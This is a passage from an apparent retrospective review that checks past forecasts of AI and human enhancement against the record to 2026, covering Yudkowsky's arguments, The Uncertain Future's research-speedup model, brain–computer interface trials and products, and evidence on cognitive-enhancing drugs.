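| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010, or earlier |
| Adults re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Links between mind and computer | 2020 |
| People modified as children begin to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading (whole brain emulation) | 2040 |

These guesses do not put machines first. AI ties with the mind–computer link, and one form of enhancement comes five years earlier. Yudkowsky favoured AI because he thought effort could bring its date forward. His reasoning about the choice of route was roughly this:

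1. Somebody has to create a superhuman mind before nanotechnology arrives, in about 2010.
2. At the current rate AI would be about ten years too late, and uploading about thirty.
3. AI is easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate, while uploading is considerably harder.
4. So people who want to win the race should work on AI.

The plan was advice about what to do, but it also forecast that AI would advance furthest if people pushed. It relied on volunteers around the world improving open-source code and on companies paying for AI that made programming cheaper. Better AI tools would then help write the next AI. Yudkowsky thought source code was a machine mind's natural environment, whereas no part of the human brain was adapted to it.

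He kept enhancement as a fallback. People might learn to notice their own rationalising by watching a scan of their brain activity, a method he considered harmless and already legal. In an emergency, tiny devices attached to individual brain cells might raise someone's intelligence enough to finish the AI. But he expected weapons to come first, because devices that work inside a body are harder to make than weapons used in the open air.

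The target of 2010 passed without a seed AI, and without the nanotechnology that was supposed to make it urgent. Both the plan and the forecast that set its deadline had failed. But radical human enhancement had not arrived by 2010 either, so the missed target is weak evidence about which would come first. Testing that requires comparing how fast each field moved once money and talent went into it. Yudkowsky's view would be wrong if heavy investment left AI stuck while similar investment produced people with much greater mental ability.

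In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) called AI one road to smarter-than-human intelligence and added, "I think it is the road we will end up taking". The chapter compares building AI to building an airliner from scratch, and enhancing humans to enlarging a living bird to the same size. The airliner is hard to build, but the bird has to survive every stage of its enlargement and still fly at the end, and nobody could manage that without understanding flight.

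This is an objection to the third step of Vinge's argument. Vinge thought that building on humans would let engineers avoid working out what a mind is. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who wanted to improve a brain radically would need that knowledge anyway, and would then have to apply it to an organ that did not evolve to be upgraded. The comparison is strongest for the extreme case he had in mind, a person scanned into a computer and then made superintelligent. It is weaker for a drug that helps people concentrate, because many medical treatments were in use before anyone knew why they worked.

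The analogy also has a weak point on the machine side, because it treats AI as a product of theory, like an aircraft. In the same chapter, Yudkowsky describes neural networks as opaque to their users and complains that such methods had gained power through decades of slow tweaking. He feared that methods of this kind might combine into an AI that nobody could make safe. Machines would then come first, as forecast, but without anyone having understood intelligence. That route would be closer to the one Vinge hoped for in humans, which was improving something that already works without knowing how it works.

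A record of brain interventions failing or causing harm whenever they push healthy people far beyond the normal range would therefore support the bird comparison. A large, safe improvement found by trial and error would be strong evidence against it.

### Cost and legality

Michael Anissimov, who worked with Yudkowsky's institute, considered AI research cheaper and less legally restricted than research on human enhancement. A programmer can test an idea by changing the code and running it, then delete the change if it fails. Testing an implant in a healthy brain requires surgeons, volunteers and official permission, and some mistakes cannot be undone.

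This reasoning is easier to check than the bird comparison because it needs no theory of intelligence. If it is right, AI researchers will complete far more trials a year, more people will be able to take part, and enhancement will advance fastest where it avoids surgery and medical approval. The cost and legal advantages of AI research could also change independently. If the best AI came to require enormously expensive computers, the cost advantage would shrink even though the legal one remained. Laws restricting AI research would have the opposite effect. A long period of fast but fruitless AI experiments would also count against the argument, because cheap trials are of little use if researchers learn nothing from them.

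### Enhancement as a way to speed up AI

Successful human enhancement might bring AI sooner, because more intelligent researchers might build it faster. All of the arguments above overlook this link by treating people and machines as competitors. A web application called The Uncertain Future expressed the idea numerically. According to the Singularity Institute's *The Uncertain Future*, most of the work on the application took place in the summer of 2008, and its release was announced in December 2009.

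In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (2009), Rayhawk, Salamon, Anissimov and colleagues argued that famous futurists, including Kurzweil in his 2005 book, presented one vivid story of the future without attaching probabilities to it. Psychologists had found that even experts become too confident in scenarios that are easy to picture. The application was designed to counter this overconfidence. Users gave separate probability distributions for how long Moore's law (the steady growth of computing power) would last, how much computation a brain model would need, whether a nuclear war would interrupt research, and other questions, and the program combined their answers. Many users found that the sequence of events they considered most likely had less than half of their total probability.

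*Question 9* introduced human enhancement as important because it "could accelerate technological progress". The detailed sub-questions were about embryo selection, in which parents choose among embryos by their genes. The first was about the year when sequencing a whole human genome would cost less than $1,000. Another covered all other enhancements, including drugs, implants and brain–computer interfaces. The user estimated how much embryo selection and these other enhancements would each multiply the speed of science.

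The sample views beside the question on other methods differed widely. One was that evolution had already optimised the brain and rules on human experiments would slow research, so gains would come slowly over the century, mostly from better interfaces. Another was that drugs and interfaces together would raise scientific productivity tenfold or more, starting almost at once. The evidence offered for this was a finding that 20% of scientists already took performance-enhancing drugs, which shows demand for such drugs but not that they work. A third was that better software and better organisation of research would bring a gain of between two and ten times without any change to the brain, which is close to Vinge's broad sense of IA.

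The multiplier shortens the wait for AI "as though time were running faster", according to The Uncertain Future's *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above*. Suppose that in 2010 AI is 40 years of ordinary research away, so it would arrive in 2050. If enhancement doubles the speed of research in 2030, the remaining 20 years of work take ten, and AI arrives in 2040.

In general, if AI needs *W* years of work at ordinary speed and enhancement multiplies that speed by *m* after *E* years, where *E* is less than *W*, AI arrives after *E* + (*W* − *E*)/*m* years. The table keeps *W* at 40 years and varies *E* and *m*.

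| Year enhancement takes effect | Speed of research afterwards | Year AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Unchanged | 2050 |
| 2030 | 1.25 times | 2046 |
| 2030 | 2 times | 2040 |
| 2030 | 10 times | 2032 |
| 2020 | 2 times | 2035 |
| 2035 | 10 times | 2036 |

Doubling the speed of science in 2020 brings AI slightly sooner than increasing it tenfold in 2035, because a speedup only shortens the work that is left. Genetic enhancement is slow, so less work would be left for it to shorten. If parents began selecting embryos in 2015 and the children became researchers at 25, the effect would start in 2040. Even if these researchers doubled the speed of science immediately, they would bring AI forward only from 2050 to 2045. If AI needed just 20 years of work from 2010, it would arrive in 2030, before they started work.

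The actual model used probabilities at each step. In this example, a user who gave equal chances to no gain, a doubling and a tenfold gain in 2030 would get 2050, 2040 and 2032 as equally likely dates for AI. The program also allowed for uncertainty about how much work AI needed and for catastrophes that would halt progress.

In the example, enhancement comes before AI in every row where it happens, but the more it speeds up research, the sooner AI follows. With a 1.25-times speedup in 2030, AI arrives 16 years later, and with a tenfold speedup it arrives two years later. Enhanced researchers would stay ahead longer only if they worked on something else or chose to delay AI.

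All of this assumes that research is limited mainly by a shortage of intelligence. If laboratories are waiting mainly for computers, money or slow experiments, smarter staff will speed them up much less. Researchers could estimate the multiplier by comparing the output of otherwise similar groups with and without an enhancement. If many scientists used a drug or device for years and their output didn't rise, its multiplier would be close to one.

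## What became of brain–computer interfaces?

When BT and Bainbridge published their dates in 2005, a New England man named Matthew Nagle was already using a brain implant to move a computer cursor. He had received it in June 2004, three years after a stabbing left him unable to move his arms or legs. He was the first user of BrainGate, a system from Brown University that the company Cyberkinetics hoped to sell. By late 2026, the best implants let people who had lost their speech talk through a computer at a third to a half of normal conversational speed, but only a couple of hundred people had one, nearly all of them in trials.

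### From a cursor to an arm

In 2006, Leigh Hochberg and colleagues described Nagle's results in *Neuronal ensemble control of prosthetic devices by a human with tetraplegia*. Nagle's implant was a silicon square about four millimetres wide. Its 96 recording electrodes reached into the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement, and a cable through his scalp connected them to a cart of computers.

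To build the decoder, technicians asked Nagle to imagine that his hand was following a moving cursor. Software then calculated the weighted sum of the cells' firing rates that best matched the cursor's known path. Using that sum, he could then move the cursor with his brain activity alone. He opened simulated emails, changed television channels while holding a conversation, and opened and closed an artificial hand. The trial also showed that his motor cortex still produced usable movement signals years after the injury, a question Wolpaw and colleagues had left open in 2002.

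A robotic arm is harder to steer than a cursor because the decoder has to supply a direction in three dimensions and a command to grasp. The Economist's *Using thought to control machines* (2018) describes a woman, paralysed by a stroke, who used BrainGate and a robotic arm to take a sip of coffee without a caregiver's help. For another user, William Kochevar, the decoder sent commands to electrodes in his arm muscles, which let him move his own arm and feed himself for the first time in eight years. Thirteen people received BrainGate between the first implant in 2004 and the start of 2018.

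Researchers usually measure cursor control in bits per second. The user clicks one highlighted square after another on a grid. If the grid has *N* squares and the user makes *C* correct and *I* incorrect clicks in *t* seconds, the rate is

*B* = log₂(*N* − 1) × (*C* − *I*) / *t*

On a grid of 900 squares, each correct click conveys about 9.8 bits, so 10 bits a second is roughly one correct click every second.

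The highest rates come from Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016. Its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, had previously operated a screen with a stick held in his mouth. Vance's *The Merge* recounts that in January 2024 a surgeon removed a disc of his skull and a robot sewed fine electrode threads into his motor cortex. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* reports that the second participant controlled a cursor within five minutes of connecting and, on the first day, beat the record for any other maker's implant. Jin (2026), in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, reported a new company record of 11.32 bits a second in October 2026. That is about 27 times the best rate in the 2002 review, 25 bits a minute, although the tests were different.

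### From letters to speech

One BrainGate user reached eight words a minute by choosing letters with a cursor. In 2021, *High-performance brain-to-text communication via handwriting*, by Francis Willett and colleagues, reported that the same man more than doubled that speed by imagining himself writing each letter by hand with a pen.

This worked because the patterns of firing for different letters are easier to tell apart than those for different keys. Straight movements towards two neighbouring keys produce similar patterns. Writing an "m" and an "s" involves different curves and changes of speed, so the two patterns change differently over time. A recurrent neural network, a program that takes account of what came just before, turned the patterns into a probability for each letter. The man wrote 90 characters a minute, about 18 words, and 94% of the characters were right. Autocorrecting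 the text afterwards raised the accuracy to more than 99%.

Speech implants record from the brain area that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and voice box while the user tries to talk. In the Stanford and UC Davis systems, a neural network estimates several times a second which speech sound the user is trying to make. A language model then searches for the most likely sequence of words that fits those sounds. The network only has to recognise about 40 sounds, so the system can offer a vocabulary of 125,000 words without recording the user attempting each one.

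Three university teams brought this to a useful level in 2023 and 2024. Willett's team at Stanford worked with a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Sean Metzger and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) placed electrodes on the surface of the brain of a woman who could not speak after a stroke. Their system also animated a face on a screen. Nicholas Card and colleagues at UC Davis worked with a man with ALS. In *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, 老孙去也 (2026) compares the three teams' results with Neuralink's, but warns that they can't simply be ranked because the electrodes, vocabularies and tests differed.

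| Study | Participant | Electrodes used | Words a minute | Vocabulary | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate, cursor typing, 2017 | Man with spinal cord injury | 192 | 8 | Any spelling | Rate counts correct letters only |
| BrainGate, handwriting, 2021 | The same man | 192 | 18 | Any spelling | 6% of characters |
| Stanford, speech, 2023 | Woman with ALS | 128 | 62 | 125,000 | 23.8% of words |
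| UCSF, speech, 2023 | Woman after a stroke | 253, on the surface | 78 | 1,024 | About 25% of words |
| UC Davis, speech, 2024 | Man with ALS | 256 | About 32 in conversation | 125,000 | Under 3% of words |
| UC Davis, home use to 2026 | The same man | 256 | 56 | 125,000 | Under 1% of words in prompted tests |
| Neuralink, speech, 2026 | One person with ALS | Up to 1,024 | 75 | 125,000 | 5.8% of words |

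The best speech implants are faster than typing but still much slower than talking. Most people type at roughly 40 to 50 words a minute on a full keyboard, and ordinary English conversation runs at about 160.

The UC Davis result is the most convincing because it comes from years of daily life. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) reports that the man used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present. He produced 183,060 sentences, nearly two million words, and kept a full-time job. At 56 words a minute, that many words would take about 580 hours of continuous talking. He rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct, which is lower than the accuracy of over 99% in prompted tests would suggest.

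Neuralink's figure of 75 words a minute comes from one participant in the first week of use. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) notes that the company had not described the test or published a full paper. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the figure was an average or a peak, or whether the participant was reading set sentences.

In September 2026 a Texas company, Paradromics, announced that its first participant, a woman in her sixties with motor neuron disease, had chosen her own words and talked to her grandchildren by phone through the implant she received in June. The announcement includes two perfectly decoded sentences but no speed or error rate. The company also found separate patterns of activity for her attempted and imagined speech. Its system is still some way from reading private thoughts, but the difference matters to people who find it tiring to try to talk.

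### Better decoders or more electrodes?

The man who typed 8 words a minute with a cursor and 18 by imagined handwriting had the same two implants throughout, which makes the comparison fairly clean. His improvement came from a neural-network decoder and from choosing a movement that gave the decoder more information, rather than from extra electrodes.

Speech decoding improved in a similar way after the Stanford team released its recordings and held a competition to decode them. By June 2024 the best entries had cut the share of wrong words from about 10% to under 6%, using the same brain signals. The leading teams combined the outputs of several decoders and had a large language model choose among them.

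The number of electrodes matters more when the goal is accuracy with a large vocabulary. From their 2023 data, Willett and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of electrodes would cut word errors by nearly half. On that estimate, moving from Stanford's 128 electrodes to UC Davis's 256 would cut the error rate from 23.8% to about 14%, but the Davis team got below 3%. Better software and more training data probably explain much of the additional improvement. The two participants also differed in how their disease had progressed and where surgeons had placed the electrodes, and nobody can separate those effects with one person in each study.

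Most of the threads implanted in Neuralink's first patient slipped out of position. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that 80–85% of his electrodes malfunctioned. His cursor control got worse, but he later exceeded his earlier speed after Neuralink changed how its software detected and translated signals from the electrodes that still worked.

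Machine learning has since also made the implants more convenient to use every day. Brain signals drift, so users have had to recalibrate their decoders repeatedly. According to Jin, Neuralink trained a general model on data from 50,000 hours of implant use to turn noisy neural firing into a steadier representation. Decoders built on it last for weeks instead of days, and some participants have gone from ten minutes of calibration a day to ten minutes a week. In one demonstration, the cursor jumps straight to the user's intended target.

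Precision Neuroscience, a New York company whose electrodes sit on a thin film on the brain's surface, argues that data is now the main limit on brain–computer interfaces. Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026) quotes its co-founder Benjamin Rapoport calling a whole-brain interface "more fundamentally, a data milestone" than a hardware one. The company has an interest in that view because it has just pooled recordings from 70 patients, but the view also fits the record of the past decade better than a count of electrodes does. Still, a language model that guesses well can hide a weak brain signal, and it will guess worst when a person says something unusual.

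Better decoders and better choices of what to decode account for most of the gain in speed since 2017. This partly supports Vinge's hope that engineers could build on the brain without a full theory of it, since the decoders' networks learned the patterns by themselves. But these systems decode attempted movement, including the movements of speech, and none has had to improve the thinking that comes before it.

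### Promises and products

Cyberkinetics ran the first BrainGate trial and planned to turn the system into an aid that paralysed people could buy, but the attempt "foundered", according to The Economist. Universities and hospitals continued the research with a new trial from 2009. No BrainGate system for controlling computers or limbs had reached the market by December 2026.

The next wave of companies made bolder promises and missed their dates too. Musk aimed to have a device in clinical use among people with disabilities by 2021, and in 2017 he thought devices for everyone else were eight to ten years away. Neuralink's first human implant came three years after the 2021 target. Facebook announced in 2017 that it was working on a way to type 100 words a minute directly from the brain without surgery, but it gave up on the headset for this in 2021. Its parent company, Meta, still does the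 research, and Meta AI's *From Brain Waves to Words*, on decoding typing without surgery, appeared in June 2026.

The first implant on general sale came from Neuracle, a less famous company with a modest goal. Its NEO, the glove controller that China approved in March 2026, has only eight electrodes. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) explains that the decoder responds when the wearer thinks about moving a hand. According to 康 (2026), in *中國腦機介面率先商用獲准 領先馬斯克 Neuralink*, eligible patients are aged 18 to 60 and have all four limbs paralysed by a neck injury. All 32 trial participants could use the device to grasp objects. That is a good result, but the task is narrow, since opening and closing a glove requires far less information than spelling a word.

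A patient in Shanghai received the first commercial implant on 13 July 2026. By mid-November doctors had written 12 commercial prescriptions, according to 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026), and a local insurance scheme had begun to cover the device.

| Company or group | People with implants | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| All Chinese groups | About 120, with the device in place for over a month | November 2026 |
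| StairMed (China) | 42, part of the Chinese total | November 2026 |
| Beinao-1 (China) | More than 40, part of the Chinese total | November 2026 |
| Neuralink | A little over 30 | November 2026 |
| Synchron | 10, in the US and Australia | November 2025 |
| Paradromics | First long-term participant | June 2026 |
| Precision Neuroscience | 70 in its data set, for hours at a time | October 2026 |

Precision's patients differ from the others because surgeons mostly placed the film during operations that the patients needed anyway. The company's atlas therefore contains a little over 180 hours of recordings, or about two and a half hours a person. Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading its electrodes through a vein to the motor cortex. The long-term implants in the table and those of university participants total around 200 worldwide.

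By December 2026, US regulators had not approved any long-term implant of this kind for sale. They had cleared the stroke-rehabilitation headset that GAO described and, in April 2025, Precision's film for up to 30 days of use. Neuralink had permission for a pivotal trial. In June 2026, Alexander found in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that several leading companies were also moving from small feasibility studies to pivotal trials, which regulators require for approval.

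Europe's nearest equivalent is a light-sensitive chip for the eye, made by the US company Science Corporation. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) marks the company with "CE", the European label for a product that may go on sale. The chip sits under the retina and passes images from camera glasses to the eye's surviving cells. In October 2025, Frank Holz and colleagues reported results for people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Of the 32 they could assess after a year, 26 read at least two more lines of an eye chart with the chip. It counts as a brain interface only under a broad definition, since it stimulates the eye.

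Neuralink's implants that send images directly to the visual cortex are further behind. Its *Clinical Trials* page listed the vision study as "upcoming" in September 2026, and the first recipient of the visual implant was a blind cat named Kaya.

### What held the field back

Surgery is the most obvious barrier. Someone who cannot speak may accept it to communicate at 56 words a minute, but a person with working hands has little reason to. In older systems, wires that passed through the scalp added a risk of infection. BrainGate users also needed a trained technician nearby. The UC Davis team greatly reduced this need by teaching the man's family to connect and start the system.

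Implants also shift slightly as the brain moves, which can damage the cells they record from, and the immune response leaves scar tissue around the electrodes. Thin, flexible threads were supposed to help, but in Neuralink's first patient they pulled out of the brain. For the second patient, the company reduced the brain's movement during surgery and the gap beneath the implant, but Musk estimated that only about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes were providing signals.

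Surface electrodes are gentler on the brain but record less detail. *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS* explains that each one measures the combined activity of many cells, so losing a few should matter less. So far, the stable devices have mostly not been the fast ones. In a study that *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* reviews, surface electrodes let a man with ALS use six spoken commands for three months without recalibration, but open conversation requires far more than six commands. The same review describes a patient who used a simple implant at home for about seven years without major technical failures.

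Trial rules add years, which is defensible because regulators want to know that an implant is safe before they ask how well it works. Neuralink's speech study will enrol about six people. Its main measure is the number of harmful events in the first 12 months, and how well participants speak is a secondary measure. Paradromics carried out its first long-term implant seven months after getting permission for its study.

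Safety is hard to judge with so few patients. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviewed the published evidence and found small patient groups that sometimes overlapped, incomplete long-term follow-up and little information from removed devices. Tu would not call any type of implant generally safe. Reported complications include wound problems and the loss of abilities that participants had come to depend on.

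People with implants can be harmed when the company that made them fails. Second Sight, a Californian firm, sold a retinal implant called Argus II in Europe from 2011 and later in the US. It stopped making the device in 2019 and left more than 350 users without reliable repairs or replacement parts. Some of them lost their artificial sight when a component failed.

Until recently, companies also had too little money to survive long trials. NeuroPace, which makes an implant that detects and interrupts epileptic seizures, took 20 years to develop it and win approval. Most investors won't wait that long. Neuralink has raised about $1.24 billion by PL Neuro's count, more than three quarters of it since November 2023. In China, companies raised more in the first four months of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (王, 2026). But Neurotech Reports declined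 to name a market leader in *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (2025) because the field had so little revenue.

China has tried to bring brain–computer interfaces to market faster with special reviews and state investment funds. In June 2026 its regulator published rules for classifying the devices, and a month later the Shanghai company NeuroXess entered the fast-track review (Qi, 2026, *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*). The makers of Beinao-1 plan to apply for approval in 2027. Faster approval will put more devices on the market, but hospitals will still have to find suitable patients, operate on them and train them.

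### Verdicts on the interface forecasts

The table shows whether each forecast came true as a demonstration, a product or a change in society. The next section covers memory implants.

| Forecast | Demonstration | Product | Change in society | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF report: broadband brain interfaces transform work, driving, war and sport, 2012–2022 | Slow links only | No | No | Missed |
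| Bainbridge's contributors: the same, 2030 | Slow links only | No | No | Far behind |
| Bainbridge's contributors: devices in the nervous system enhance performance, 2030 | Not for thinking | No | No | No sign yet |
| Bainbridge's contributors: blindness, deafness and immobility largely overcome, 2035 | Partly | For some patients | Mainly for deafness | Behind |
| Bainbridge's contributors: soldiers control weapons by thought, 2045 | In a simulator | No | No | Too early to judge |
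| BT: direct nerve stimulation, 2011–2015, and a link to the sense organs, 2013–2017 | Before 2005 | Before 2005 | Among deaf people | True, but already true when made |
| BT: thought recognition as everyday input, 2016–2020 | Before 2005 | Medical only, and late | No | Missed |
| BT: electronic brain implants, 2020s | Before 2005 | Before 2005, as medicine | No | True only in the medical sense |
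| BT: full direct brain link, 2020s | Partial | No | No | No sign yet |
| BT: network-based telepathy, 2020s | A single crude signal | No | No | No sign yet |
| BT: brain "add-ons" and an interface that replaces learning, 2030s | No | No | No | Too early to judge |
| Kurzweil: most people have neural implants, 2020s | For patients | For patients | No | Almost certain to fail |

BT's successes depend on devices that doctors were already using in 2005. Cochlear implants turn sound into electrical signals for the hearing nerve, and deep-brain stimulators help control the tremor of Parkinson's disease. By 2018, over 300,000 people had cochlear implants and around 150,000 had deep-brain stimulators. If those devices count as electronic brain implants, BT's entry was already true when it appeared and gave readers no new information.

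The same figures add up to about six people in every 100,000 worldwide, all of them patients, far short of the majority that Kurzweil forecast by the end of 2029. No company is yet trialing a device for healthy people, and a surgical product that hasn't reached trials cannot reach billions of users in three years.

A 2013 demonstration could count as technically fulfilling the forecast of "telepathy." Rajesh Rao at the University of Washington imagined pressing a key, and a computer detected the signal from his scalp. The computer sent it across campus to a magnetic coil over the head of his colleague Andrea Stocco, whose finger then twitched. This was communication between brains over a network, but it carried one bit, was slower than a text message, and was less than most readers in 2005 would have expected.

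The forecast that soldiers would control vehicles and weapons instantly still has 19 years to come true. In 2015 the head of DARPA, the US defence research agency, said that a paralysed woman with a brain implant had flown a simulated F-35 fighter.

Bainbridge's contributors also expected brain monitoring to help teachers by 2025. Headbands that record brain activity from the scalp are on sale, and in 2019 a Chinese primary school made pupils wear them to measure attention. The local authorities ended the practice after a public outcry. The technology reached the market as forecast, but it has not changed teaching.

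The broadband interface is the most important of these forecasts because the comparison with AI depends on it. Its contributors expected it by 2030. The fastest cursor control, 11.32 bits a second, is about a ninth of the 100 bits a second that Vinge thought in 1993 might be feasible. It is also well within the range of 1 to 50 bits a second that Schalk gave for ordinary human communication. No interface yet carries information faster than the eyes, ears and mouth, so nobody has a commercial reason to put one in a factory or a car. Schalk forecast pervasive changes "in the coming decades", which can't be proved wrong because it has no end date, but after 18 years the changes have reached only patients.

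Most of the forecasts judged "missed" here are so far only late. The medical devices work and are improving, which counts against the idea that brain interfaces are impossible. For healthy people, demand is as much in doubt as the engineering. The Economist pointed out in 2018 that anyone who wants to type hands-free can more easily dictate to a voice assistant than have brain surgery. Such cheap alternatives could mean that the mass-market forecasts never come true.

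### Has any device enhanced a healthy person?

No brain–computer interface had raised a healthy person's mental ability above normal by December 2026. The nearest thing to an exception is cursor control, where several paralysed people with Neuralink implants have exceeded the speed of a typical able-bodied person using a mouse, which Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) puts at 8 to 10 bits a second.

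This is a real but small achievement. Neuralink made the comparison itself, between people who practise with a device they depend on and average mouse users. Clicking squares quickly is also a motor skill, so a higher score doesn't show that anyone reasons or remembers better. No healthy person has tried the implant, so nobody knows whether it would help someone whose hands work. According to Contrary Research, Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the technology has proved safe in patients.

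A few healthy researchers have experimented on themselves. In 2002 the British engineer Kevin Warwick had an electrode array implanted in a nerve in his arm and connected it to an ultrasonic sensor. Blindfolded, he could feel when an object was close. This was a new sense of a sort, although a vibrating pad on the skin could have given him the same warning without surgery.

Philip Kennedy, who invented the glass-cone electrode described in the 2002 review, argued in *Brain-machine interfaces as a challenge to the “moment of singularity”* (2014) that implants could keep people a step ahead of intelligent computers. That same year he paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes into his own healthy brain, because he wanted recordings from someone who could still speak. He woke up unable to talk properly. His speech came back and he collected some weeks of data, but the wound did not close over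 the electronics, and surgeons had to remove most of them.

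## What became of drugs, stimulation, memory implants and genetic selection for intelligence?

Many people in the 2000s expected drugs to be the first form of enhancement to arrive, because a pill needs no surgery and some candidates were already in pharmacies. In a 2005 volume edited by Bainbridge and Roco, Wrye Sententia cited a count of at least 60 companies working on new memory drugs, with about 40 experimental drugs in human trials. The companies were aiming to treat Alzheimer's disease and the forgetfulness of old age, but Sententia thought drugs for people with healthy memories were a likely next step. One 76-year-old in a trial of CX516 remembered fewer than five words from a list of 20 at the start and 14 by the second week. After the study, the patient wanted more of the drug and did not care whether getting it was legal.

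Zack Lynch's chapter covered the years to 2035. He divided economic history since 1770 into waves of about 50 years, each driven by new technologies, and forecast a neurotechnology wave from 2010 to 2060. He expected firms whose staff used these tools to outcompete the rest. Financial traders, for instance, might take drugs to steady their emotions whenever they entered a state in which they had lost money before. Lynch also expected legal disputes by the 2020s over whether people would have to use neurotechnology just to compete.

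*Poll results* (Maher, 2008) described an informal online survey by the journal Nature, which 1,400 people answered. One in five had taken drugs to improve their focus, concentration or memory without a medical reason. Of these users, 62% had taken methylphenidate (Ritalin), a stimulant for attention-deficit disorder, and 44% modafinil, which doctors prescribe for sleep disorders. About half reported unpleasant side effects. Respondents chose whether to take part, and people who used such drugs may have been more willing to answer, so the poll cannot support the claim in The Uncertain Future that 20% of scientists took them.

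That December the law professor Henry Greely and six colleagues argued in a Nature commentary that competent adults should be free to use cognitive-enhancing drugs and called for research on their risks and benefits.

### Stimulants in healthy people

Researchers usually report a drug's effect as a standardised mean difference. They subtract the average score on placebo from the average score on the drug, then divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. An improvement of 0.2 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

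*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies of adults who were not short of sleep. Modafinil improved overall performance by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate by 0.21, while d-amphetamine had no detectable effect. Methylphenidate improved recall by 0.43 and sustained attention by 0.42. Modafinil's clearest benefit was 0.28, in updating (replacing old items in memory with new ones). *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) pooled 19 placebo-controlled trials and found a similar overall improvement of 0.10.

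Earlier estimates were much higher. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 review, cites a meta-analysis by Repantis and colleagues that found an effect of 1.4 for methylphenidate, far larger than any in the 2020 results.

Most of these experiments tested people in their twenties a few hours after a single dose, whereas students and scientists may take the drugs repeatedly and when they are tired. Repantis and colleagues found that modafinil helped sleep-deprived people more, so the laboratory averages could understate its value on a night shift. But the drug is then making up for lost sleep, which is closer to restoration than to enhancement.

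The standard tests are also much simpler than most skilled work. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder task, the knapsack problem. The player is given items with different weights and values, and has to pack the most valuable combination that stays under a weight limit. Choosing the items with the most value per unit of weight solves the easy puzzles but can fail on the hard ones, and the number of combinations soon becomes too large to check as items are added. Planning a delivery route is difficult in a similar way.

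Forty people aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart. They took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, one at each session, and then tried eight puzzles, twice each. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which treatment they had taken. Bowman and colleagues had expected the drugs to increase effort and therefore performance.

Effort increased, most clearly with the two stimulants. On methylphenidate, people spent about 29 seconds longer on a puzzle and made about six more moves. They spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. Yet the drugs did not significantly change the chance of finding the best solution, and the value of what people packed fell slightly. Each move also achieved less, by about as much as if the puzzle had been 1.5 points harder on a difficulty scale from 0 to 4.

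When people were on a drug, the first full knapsack they tried had less in common with the best one, which suggests that they searched less systematically. People who made unusually good use of their moves on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while those who had used their moves less well improved. This reversal comes from one experiment with 40 people and high single doses, so it needs repeating. If it holds, the drugs would be least useful to the people best at such problems, which would make them less promising as a way to speed up research.

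A placebo-controlled study of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, had even more negative results. *Enhancement stimulants* reports that the study found no drug effect on any of its many measures of memory, creativity and executive function (the abilities people use to plan and control their behaviour). The study was large enough to detect medium effects but could have missed small ones.

Users often believe that these drugs make them think better, but Roberts and colleagues point out that the evidence does not support this. The extra effort seen in the knapsack experiment could plausibly explain the belief, since a student who works for longer may get more done and credit the drug with sharper thinking.

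### What happened to the memory drugs

The experimental compounds on Sententia's list did worse than the old stimulants. CX516 strengthens the response of AMPA receptors, which help brain cells change their connections during learning. Donald Goff and colleagues gave it or a placebo to 105 people with schizophrenia for four weeks and reported in 2008 that it had not improved their thinking. A smaller trial in people with fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability, found no improvement in memory either. The impressive word-list results came from one 76-year-old, with no placebo for comparison, and people often improve at a test by repeating it.

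SGS742 blocks a receptor through which brain cells reduce one another's activity. Years later, researchers tried it in people with a rare metabolic disorder and again found no cognitive benefit. MEM 1414, which slows the breakdown of a signalling molecule involved in forming memories, was eventually tested as an asthma treatment. None of the three had reached the market as a memory drug by December 2026.

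The other two drugs on the list, donepezil (Aricept) and memantine, were already on sale for Alzheimer's disease and ease its symptoms for a while. Newer antibody treatments such as lecanemab modestly slow the decline but do not bring back lost memories. Despite a huge market and dozens of candidates, pharmaceutical companies failed even at the easier task of restoring memory to people who had lost it.

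### Brain training and electrical stimulation

In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that practising a working-memory task had improved fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. If they were right, an inexpensive computer exercise could raise intelligence, which the drugs could not do. Brain training became a multibillion-dollar industry.

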